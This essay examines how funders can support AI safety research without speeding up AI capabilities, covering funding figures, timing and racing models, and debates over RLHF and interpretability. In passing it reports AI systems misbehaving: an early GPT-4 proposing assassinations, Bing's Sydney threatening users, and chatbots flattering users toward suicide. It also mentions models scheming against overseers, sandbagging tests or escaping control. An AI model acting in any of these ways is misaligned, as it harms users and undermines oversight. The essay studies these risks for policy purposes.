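# Funding AI safety research without speeding up AI capabilities

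## What separates safety research from capabilities research, and who pays for each

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is meant to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Both need the same computing power and machine learning expertise, and they often use the same methods, so money that a foundation or government gives for safety can also make AI more powerful sooner. Funders disagree about how often that happens and what to do about it. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from using the same words for different things.

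### The basic terms

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines an AI system as more capable if it does better at some set of tasks, or does equally well on average across a wider set. By this definition, finding a way for a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots) to take in a longer text at once is capabilities research. Work on "model organisms of misalignment", in which researchers deliberately produce a dangerous failure in a model under laboratory conditions to study it, is an example of safety research.

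Alignment is the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intends. If a developer does not want its chatbot to help users build biological weapons, a well-aligned chatbot refuses those requests. Alignment is only one part of safety, because a system can cause accidents for other technical reasons, and a system that does what a malicious developer intends is aligned but dangerous.

A capabilities externality is a speed-up in AI capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. For example, researchers in mechanistic interpretability study trained networks to find out what procedures they have learned, partly in the hope of catching a model that deceives people. In 2023, a team working on longer inputs for language models wrote that their advance "would not have been possible" without inspiration from that research. Guest and colleagues, who report the case, would still be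 surprised if speeding up capabilities were a major effect of alignment work, since so many people are trying to do that on purpose.

Often one technique directly improves both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers used it in 2020 to make models write better summaries, and in 2022 to make them more likely to decline harmful requests. The result depends on what the judges reward, so a grant for "better RLHF" could pay for either kind of work. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with a round of RLHF for helpfulness, then a round for harmlessness. An outside tester who had access between the two rounds found that the model would do its best to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it named leaders of the field and proposed assassinating them.

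### Bostrom's principle, and its narrowing to AI

The idea of favoring protective technologies over dangerous ones is older than today's AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it differential technological development. He argued that no ban could reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended that people try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

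In the same passage, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because he thought its dangers would have to be faced eventually and having it early would help against other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the passage with a commentary. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective, and he wonders how far such classifications simply reflect whatever danger people are worried about at the time. He gives other cases that are hard to classify. A missile shield may make a country readier to strike first, even though it looks defensive. Some well-informed people have told him that brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. Nielsen keeps the principle but doubts that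 it is defined well enough for long-range decisions, and he wants independent people to re-examine regularly whether each line of work still qualifies.

Writers on AI have applied the principle within a single field. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* asks safety researchers to watch their own work's side effects on capabilities and to speed up safety relative to capabilities. Guest and colleagues express the principle as a ratio, with society wanting a lot of progress on safeguards for each unit of progress on potentially dangerous capabilities. Applying the principle within AI makes it more useful for judging grants, but loses the clear separation that made Bostrom's biological example easy. A government can fund a vaccine without funding a weaponised germ, because they are separate objects. A language model's refusals and skills are in the same network, and the same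 training may have produced both. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, calls this "safety-capability entanglement" and adds that some critical safety measures may need advanced capabilities.

### Intention, subject or effect

Asking researchers what they are trying to achieve is the easiest way to classify a project as safety or capabilities research, but it is unreliable. It misses every unintended effect, including the interpretability case above. Applicants also know what the funder hopes to hear, and Guest and colleagues warn that researchers may present capabilities work as risk reduction to get public money. Even people who sincerely want to reduce risk may advance capabilities. By Guest and colleagues' account, worry about large-scale AI risk played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, which went on to lead the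 advance of capabilities.

A funder can instead choose projects by subject and publish a list of subjects that qualify. Guest and colleagues offer one, largely from earlier work by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside: keeping systems from seeking more power than they need, making them honest, and detecting when a system behaves in a novel way. They add the model organisms described earlier. Such lists are clear and available to applicants, but "honesty" also covers getting a chatbot to answer everyday questions accurately, which any company would pay for. Some reviewers of the paper disagreed with its examples, and Guest and colleagues concede that whether research qualifies may depend on the details of each project.

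The remaining criterion is the work's effect, meaning how much it improved safety compared with how much it improved general ability. This comes closest to what a funder cares about, but it is hard to measure. Users and benchmarks quickly show whether a system has become more useful, whereas large-scale risk depends on rare circumstances that developers can hardly reproduce before release. A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general. More capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers, as the textbook chapter points out, and the same reasoning ability may make them better at deceiving people. Researchers have tested for this by correlating safety scores with general capability across many models. An effect can also only be measured once the work exists, so someone reading a proposal has to rely on the applicants' intention, their subject,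 and a guess about the effect.

### The dispute over "alignment"

Researchers use the word "alignment" for goals that can conflict. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, describe three. Many engineers mean task reliability, which means that a system reliably does what its users or developers want. Researchers who study AI's effects on society ask about social judiciousness, meaning whether a system creates or worsens harmful trends once people use it. A video recommender that maximises clicks as its designers wished passes on task reliability but fails on social judiciousness if it leaves its viewers addicted or polarised. The phrase "AI alignment" itself came out of the worry that future systems smarter than people might pursue goals of their own and end up beyond human control, and in that tradition alignment means takeover avoidance.

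A project to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, improves task reliability. It may also improve social judiciousness, since less misinformation spreads. Someone concerned about AI takeover may object to the project because it makes the model more competent. A model that better understands its own situation could scheme more effectively against its overseers or deliberately do badly on their tests.

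Jha and colleagues have no data on how often the goals conflict, and they list as an open question how far reducing hallucinations increases the abilities relevant to scheming. They also accept that some work suits everyone, such as filtering the material that models learn from. I think the paper shows little more than that conflicts are possible, but that possibility still matters when somebody drafts a funding programme. An unqualified call for "alignment research" would cover the hallucination project, which may well be excellent but which an AI company would gladly have paid for. The definition in Guest and colleagues has the same weakness because it refers to the developer's intention, so they add the condition that institutions acting in the public interest should support alignment work that specifically reduces the risk of accidents or misuse.

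### How much money there is

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform through which donors fund projects, provides a detailed count of philanthropic funding. The bulletin, updated on 1 November 2026, gives a figure for each funder and an explanation of where it came from. Many of the figures are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
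| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Public grant lists for 2025; its own announcement for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate; no public list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A staff member's post; a target from a hiring page no longer online |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The 2026 figure is an upper limit across all its focus areas |
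| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Its own totals; main round only for 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Estimate; private communication |
| Five smaller funders together | about $17m | about $53m | Mixed |

The rows add up to roughly $570m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026. Some money appears twice, as when Coefficient Giving makes a grant to another organisation that then makes grants of its own. The totals also include training programmes, events and policy work, so spending on research alone is lower by an amount the table doesn't show.

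Coefficient Giving is the dominant funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expects more than $1bn in 2026, including $352m from August alone. Manifund gives a higher figure for 2025 because it added together two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more widely. Using the lower figure reduces the 2025 total to about $510m. With either figure, funding has grown steeply since 2019, for which *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $40m, though that covered only donors from the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity by evidence. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been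 in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

Government spending is much harder to estimate. Manifund mentions public programmes but doesn't total their spending. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27m, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. Nobody has published how much each backer gave, so the taxpayer's share is unknown. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university-led work on interpretability, control and robustness. Its current round offers awards of about $1.5m over one year.

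Companies' gifts to outside researchers are also partly on record. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power it valued at $250m, spread over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of just over $10m in 2023, gave out most of it in 2024 and 2025, and seems to be winding it down. None of this includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which is probably the largest missing amount. That spending depends heavily on how the companies divide their computing power.

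Spending on AI development is far larger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company spent $7.3bn on computing and infrastructure in 2025, about thirteen times the total in Manifund's table for that year. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95bn, up from $2.33bn a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The comparison with Manifund's table is rough, since Anthropic's bill includes the cost of running Claude for customers and presumably some safety research, but leaves out researchers' salaries and every other AI company. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research may make capabilities advance faster than its safety work, according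 to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

### Where public money adds something

A company that sells access to a chatbot has a strong reason to pay for research that makes the chatbot do what customers ask. If a foundation funds the same research, its money may only replace what the company would have spent anyway. For this reason, Guest and colleagues advise favouring the work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness.

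Guest and colleagues give several reasons to expect that companies neglect work on reducing large-scale risks. A developer that spends heavily on this work may lose ground to one that does not. Progress on risk is hard to see, so it attracts less attention inside a company than progress on a benchmark. A developer may also collect much of the value its systems create without bearing an equal share of the damage if they cause a catastrophe. Blomquist and colleagues similarly describe safer AI as a public good, which benefits everyone, including rivals who paid nothing towards it, while whoever does the work bears the cost. This economic reasoning is plausible, but Guest and colleagues say they have not tried to assess how much of the benefit or the risk developers actually bear.

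The advice applies most clearly to safety research that doesn't make models more useful to customers. Few customers want a model that researchers have trained to deceive, so it is natural for a foundation to support work on model organisms, but not work to improve a chatbot's accuracy, even if the applicants call it alignment. A funder with a small budget could perhaps support only research with little commercial value. One that commits a billion dollars a year may find that it and others have already funded the best of those projects, and that its next most valuable grant would go to research that also helps somebody sell a product.

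## Whether to fund faster AI, safety research or more time

A funder who worries about AI has to choose an aim before choosing whom to fund. Some people would speed up AI as a whole because they think waiting is more dangerous than developing advanced AI. Others would speed up only safety research, or slow the whole field so that safety can catch up. The computer scientist Stephen Casper would stop research on aligning very powerful systems and put the effort into governance. A foundation can split its budget between these aims, but its grants may then work against each other, for example if one helps a company release models sooner and another funds a campaign for slower development.

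### Speeding up AI in general

The simplest argument for speed is that people die while superintelligence is delayed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any person, could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without surgery and may die during it. In his first calculation, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it today with a probability x of killing everyone gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. This limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised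 remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be one in three.

Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety work keeps lowering the risk. The best delay is usually under ten years. It is longest when safety progress is neither very fast, which makes a long wait unnecessary, nor very slow, which makes it pointless. For many of his parameter settings, the best plan is to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, sums this up as slowing down "at the very end of the exponential". Bostrom warns, however, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

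These calculations count only the interests of people already alive. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that, for someone who counts those generations, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had meant to analyse that standpoint too, but left it out for length. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not argue that counting only people already alive is correct. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A charity that exists to protect future generations should not base its timetable on Bostrom's tables, though a health ministry might reasonably give them more weight.

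Faster AI development could also shorten people's exposure to other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies. Together, these dangers carry about an 8% chance of existential catastrophe (extinction or an equally permanent loss) this century, compared with 10% for AI. If a safe superintelligence could remove most of that 8%, there would be some value in getting it early.

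Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build a general model of this idea, covering all technology and not just AI. Every level of technology A carries some yearly chance of catastrophe, δ(A), which they call the hazard rate. To find the total risk over all future time, X, they add up the hazard at every level, divided by the speed at which technology passes through that level (Ȧ):

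X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

The chance that civilisation survives is e^(−X). Speed is in the denominator of X, so passing through a range of levels twice as fast halves the risk from that range. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so hurrying cannot make things worse. If it does fall, hurrying brings the safe period closer. Standing still is the worst choice, because even a small hazard makes catastrophe nearly certain if it lasts for ever. Returning the world to its state in 1924 would lower the hazard for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again after every such reset.

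Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. The hazard rises while people are poor and falls once they can afford precautions, as some economists think pollution does. In an example with a hazard of 0.1% a year today, civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Their revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

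Technology enthusiasts welcomed this. The Faster, Please! newsletter essay *AI acceleration* is subtitled "the solution to AI risk", and 2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026) tells business executives that risk "is outrun". The model gives much less support to a grant for faster AI, for reasons that Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly give themselves. In the model, everything speeds up at once, including vaccines, wealth and government. They also consider a case in which dangerous technology accelerates while protective policies improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of survival can then drop to zero. A funder who pays for AI capabilities is much closer to that case, because the grant moves one technology ahead of the institutions that have to manage it.

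Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also depends on the kind of danger. If the danger comes from having a technology, less time with it means less risk. If it comes from developing the technology for the first time, as when an AI escapes control during training, speed may make no difference, and it increases the risk if running many dangerous experiments at once is worse than running them in turn. Their main results also assume that governments regulate well, and they say they have not made a case against regulation, since growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. If AI arriving ten years earlier raised the danger from it by just one percentage point, because safety work was less advanced, that would outweigh the 0.7-point benefit in their example.

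Many people at AI companies give another reason for speed: safety research needs the newest models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject racing in *Against racing to AGI* but set out this argument fairly. Findings about weak systems may not hold for strong ones, and strong systems could do some of the alignment research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher for this purpose. But if alignment research can advance only as fast as the frontier does, neither slowing the frontier nor speeding it up would help alignment, because each new level of capability would arrive with the same amount of safety work behind it. A foundation that accepts the argument should pay for researchers to have access to frontier models, which doesn't require the frontier to move faster.

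### Speeding up safety alone

The best argument for funding only safety work is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result fails if danger depends on how far AI's abilities have outrun people's means of controlling them. In that case, a funder should care more about which kind of research advances than about the speed of research overall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this for Bostrom's example of vaccines and pathogens, where backing vaccine research and discouraging pathogen research may lower risk more than changing the speed of all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly argues that if transformative AI could come soon, putting protective technology first for several years could be quite valuable.

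This position also suits foundations, because they can pay for interpretability research next month without a treaty, a new law or the consent of any AI company. Guest and colleagues recommend the position to governments, and much of Coefficient Giving's spending fits it.

Nielsen has two objections that apply even when everyone agrees on what counts as dangerous. One is about who decides. Anyone who favours protective technology already assumes that "the cure for technology is more technology", and every such programme gives more power to people who understand and build technology, at the expense of those who don't. Bostrom's original list of technologies to promote included surveillance, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny. A committee of machine learning researchers awarding safety grants will tend to see problems that their own field can solve. Lay members could widen its view,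 and Nielsen wonders whether prediction markets could help with the independent reviews he wants.

Nielsen's other objection is that nobody may be able to steer the order of inventions far ahead. He writes that it can seem wiser to wait and respond to problems that are close or well understood. His examples suggest that people can hold a technology back for years. Public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear power that had commercial promise, largely by making them expensive. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has used it to limit what China can buy. Nielsen thinks Bostrom is too quick to dismiss bans for being imperfect, since a door lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. But neither the nuclear example nor the chip example shows anyone speeding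 up a protective technology so that it was ready before the danger it was meant for. AI safety funders have an easier task than steering inventions far ahead, because they are mostly trying to influence the next few years of a technology that already exists.

A harder problem is that even when the research succeeds, a safety method works only if developers adopt it, and a research funder can't make them do so. Nielsen points out that making one system safe doesn't make other people's systems safe, and that small teams often match frontier models within a few years.

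### Buying time

People who want to slow AI down argue that safety research needs time as well as money. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. Less safety work has then been done by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. This assumes that the amount of safety work depends on time. A funder could make up some of the loss by hiring more people, but ten times as many researchers won't always finish the work ten times as fast.

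Slowing down also makes some safety research more useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI is less capable than the most capable system it knows how to handle. The developer can test for dangerous abilities to see when it is getting close to that limit, but the warning does little good if competition prevents it from stopping. Methods of controlling an untrustworthy AI are also of little use if the developer can't stop, because most researchers expect them to work only up to a certain level of ability. Funders who have already paid for such tests therefore have a reason to fund work that would let developers act on the results.

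*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition can push AI developers to take less care. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The less care the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much teams dislike losing to each other. When everyone knows everyone's skill and enmity is high, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, because a close rival could drop its precautions and overtake. Extra teams and extra enmity can therefore raise the risk. More surprisingly, so can information, because a team that knows exactly where it stands may take less care than one that has to guess. Paying for public rankings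 of AI companies' capabilities could therefore increase the risk.

Governments that want to race usually fear what a rival would do with AGI. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the United States government says it is "imperative" that the country and its allies win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the reasoning with illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other country gets 0. They argue that the added risk of catastrophe should cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. But a country that is sure its rival will race still does better by racing, since 1 is more than 0. They admit they are unsure about that case. Their argument depends on rivals being open to persuasion and on winning being worth less than it seems, because AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models.

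In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A year earlier, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had counted him among the advocates of racing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Amodei argues for spending the time gained by slower development on safety research. The news agency ANI (September 2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, lists his three steps: outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators may find reasons to slow down, but they don't slow development by themselves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed more specific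 measures, including a monthly ceiling on risk, limits on the model that companies may use for research, and a minimum share of computing power for safety research.

It is hard to know how much time such rules would gain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for the delay when a company devotes a smaller share of its computing power to capabilities research. In the main scenario of Gan's paper on computing power, AI takes 18 months to go from automating most programming to outperforming top experts. With that scenario's figures, the formula implies that halving the share for capabilities research would lengthen the 18 months to about 22. The delay is only about four months because total computing power keeps growing and because halving the computing power for research cuts its speed by less than half. These are assumptions, but they suggest that a mild restriction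 would gain a few months and that gaining years would require a much stricter one.

A slower pace has dangers too. People spend longer with each generation of risky models, which gives them more time to misuse them. Casper, who favours slowing down, sees some merit in a comparison with rock climbing, where it is better for equipment to fail a few feet off the ground than high up. If mistakes are inevitable, it may help to make them while AI is still weak. A pause that binds only careful companies also lets careless ones take the lead.

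A foundation can't slow a company down directly, but it can pay for the groundwork for a slowdown, such as drafting laws and treaties or developing ways to check from outside what large collections of chips are doing. That work may go unused for years and then matter a great deal after an accident. Casper thinks a treaty to slow AI is outside mainstream politics for now, but wants people to be ready in case a large incident changes that.

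### Funding governance and not alignment

Casper explained his position most fully in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Casper has worked at the UK AI Security Institute and is about to join the Harvard Kennedy School. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–10% and regards preventing it as the top priority. But he would "halt the research enterprise" of making superintelligent systems do what their creators want, including automated alignment research and scalable oversight.

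Casper argues in part that alignment protects people only from mistakes by careful, well-meaning developers. He expects most harm to come from people who are careless or malicious, or from the gradual concentration of power in a few companies. In 2025 a version of ChatGPT flattered its users so much that it sometimes encouraged suicide, and xAI's Grok praised Hitler. Around the turn of the year, Grok also let users undress people in photographs. Casper says researchers had understood how to prevent such failures since 2023, and that the companies hadn't done it.

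Casper's longest example is about image generators. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filtered training data, blocked prompts and account bans, and he has never found evidence that any online community regularly used it for fake pornography of real people. In August 2022 Stable Diffusion came out with similar abilities and very little protection, and anyone could download it. Sexual deepfakes have spread ever since. He concludes that one company's safe product did very little to make the rest of the world safe.

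He also thinks alignment research draws attention away from the companies. They can cite it as their answer to danger, and so avoid questions about their business models or whether they should build a given system at all.

Casper's most serious charge is that successful alignment research could raise the total risk. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines could lead people to burn more coal, because they would find more uses for cheaper power. Casper argues that, in the same way, a company that believes it can control a very powerful system will build and release more powerful systems. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the related conclusion that selfish developers should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk.

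Casper's examples support his first claim much better than the last. They show that known safeguards fail when companies don't use them, which is a good reason to pay for regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that alignment deals with only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they list, and does nothing by itself about deliberate misuse, a preventive war over AGI, a gradual handover of power to machines, or a series of shocks that wears society down. But nothing in the history of DALL-E 2 suggests that OpenAI's precautions made Stable Diffusion worse. Total risk rises in the way Casper fears only if use grows by more than safety improves. If alignment research halves the chance of disaster from each release, companies would have to make more than twice as many equally dangerous releases before total risk rose. Casper finds this plausible but gives no measurement. He also describes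 companies that move fast whatever the danger, and such companies will not speed up much when the danger falls.

Casper expects people to notice when things go wrong and correct them, as they have so far. Shapira objects that the first superintelligence to escape control might leave nobody able to correct anything. In that case, somebody has to work out how to align superintelligence beforehand, and stopping the research would be a terrible mistake. Casper replies that even then, a reckless developer would probably be to blame for ignoring known methods. That reply works only if adequate methods exist for superintelligence, which alignment researchers dispute.

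His position still allows for technical grants. He exempts research that deliberately removes dangerous abilities from a model, and he spends about half his own time on technical work, mainly on safeguards that keep working after someone retrains a freely downloadable model on harmful data. A foundation that agreed with him would fund that kind of research alongside work on legal liability, outside scrutiny of companies and society's ability to withstand accidents.

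### Speeding up selected applications

Some uses of AI might help people deal with the rest of it, and a funder could speed up those uses without speeding up frontier AI in general. AI tools could help detect a new disease early, find security holes before attackers do, or help negotiators check an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that current language models can improve political deliberation. Nielsen has doubts about sorting technologies into protective and dangerous, but he now thinks it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence itself to develop defences.

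The proposal keeps some of the benefits that make speed attractive, without requiring more capable models. It works best when a grant adapts a model already on sale to a task no customer will pay for, such as monitoring waste water for new pathogens. It works badly when the application needs abilities that no model has yet, because the grant then becomes a reason to build a stronger model. Nielsen's difficulty with classification also applies here, since a program that finds security holes is useful to both attackers and defenders, and one that improves deliberation could also be used to manipulate it. Software also cannot speed up every kind of response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that passing a law takes time, particularly in a democracy, and that cultures and institutions adapt slowly.

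### Beliefs that should change a funder's mind

How long to wait before launching AI depends on how quickly safety improves and how dangerous it is to wait. Bostrom summarises a rule from a 2021 model by Binder, which says to launch once the chance of success is growing by no greater a percentage each year than the yearly background risk. Suppose the risk from AI is 10%. If other dangers have about a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, which is roughly what Ord's estimates imply when spread over the century, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it cuts the AI risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5% of people now alive die each year, so someone who counts only them should wait only if a year of safety work cuts the AI risk by more than two points. Whom to count changes the required reduction more than twentyfold, so a board should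 decide that before it debates forecasts.

A funder of safety research should consider which models useful results come from. If studies of two-year-old models keep producing methods that work on new ones, researchers can make good use of extra time, and slowing frontier AI development becomes more attractive. If nearly every important finding requires a model released last month, extra time is less valuable and access to new models matters more. The choice also depends on whether anyone can act on a bad test result. Better tests are worth funding once a government or company has shown that it will stop a profitable project because of one. Until then, some of the money would do more good if spent on the laws and agreements that make stopping possible.

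Casper's view should become more convincing if companies keep causing harm by neglecting precautions they already know about, or if better alignment is regularly followed by riskier releases. It should become less convincing if careful developers using the best available methods still find their systems doing things nobody intended. Anyone who funds safety research without trying to change the overall pace of AI development has to believe that most of the money will go toward safety rather than making AI more capable.

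## How money for safety research can speed up capabilities

A safety grant can make matters worse even when the researchers are honest and the work succeeds. Guest and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. The grant may advance capabilities more than safeguards, or make people think AI is safer than it is. It may make a system safe enough that its developer is willing to release it, even though it is still too dangerous for everyone else. Or it may give someone who wants to do harm better control over AI. Guest and colleagues still expect alignment funding to be very beneficial if funders guard against these problems.

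Safety funding can help capabilities more than it helps safeguards. Alignment makes AI products more useful, and their sales pay for the next model. Engineers can use findings from safety research to build stronger systems. People who want to advance capabilities can obtain safety money, and warnings about powerful AI can persuade others to build it. The cases below suggest that these effects are real, but nobody has measured them well.

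### Better products, and the dispute over RLHF

When a developer makes a chatbot more reliable, more people pay for it, and the developer can spend the revenue on training a stronger model. Competitors then invest more too, as when Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out. A more useful model also helps engineers build its successor. Research aimed purely at reducing risk can have the same effects, because a developer will use a less risky model in more places. Interpretability might also help a company satisfy laws that require explainable decisions, and so release a product sooner.

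RLHF is the most debated case. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), soon after ChatGPT's release. He had wanted to study harder problems, such as how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. One proposal is to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human. Such schemes need much of the same machinery as RLHF, and most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He argues that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by reasoning about it.

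Christiano thought that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He added that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to accelerate it. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

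In the comments, Oliver Habryka replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that this was like adding about $10bn to investment in capabilities. He claimed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released earlier. Christiano thought other factors mattered more: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold conversations and made it easy for anyone to try, the underlying model had improved, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He believed that a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have been about as successful.

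Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka put the delay at 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building AGI and that more companies would join the race. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies that RLHF alone accounted for at least 4 to 8 weeks. On Christiano's view, RLHF's share would be much smaller, since another method could have replaced it.

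Two comparisons might have shown how much RLHF contributed, but neither isolated its effect. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on highly rated sample answers and the next version with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the second was better by a real but modest amount, though OpenAI may also have changed the training data. In early 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that threatened some of its users. Habryka took Sydney as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't good enough to sell, but the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was another forum member's guess. Others answered that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly.

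Another commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding them up. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even when others would have done it eventually, and that the harm has to be compared with the benefit. That answer is right, but it also means that a funder who says the capabilities gain "would have happened anyway" has to apply the same discount to the safety gain before working out whether a project does at least as much good as harm.

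Two of Christiano's concessions matter more to a funder than the argument over weeks. He acknowledged that the more ambitious methods he had hoped to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime. He also thought the case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all was stronger than the case against their work on RLHF.

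A funder in 2017 would have had to guess at RLHF's commercial value, since the method was still unproven on language models. By 2020, its value was much easier to judge. Christiano recalls that his team's follow-up research looked ready for use in products, and that colleagues began using it that way. A foundation asked to renew support then could have seen that OpenAI had its own reasons to pay for the work, and moved its money to the problems that RLHF leaves unsolved.

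### Interpretability findings in new model designs

Interpretability research can help capabilities more directly when engineers use an explanation of how one network performs a task to design another that does it more efficiently. The December 2022 architecture H3, or "Hungry Hungry Hippos", was the case that prompted *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

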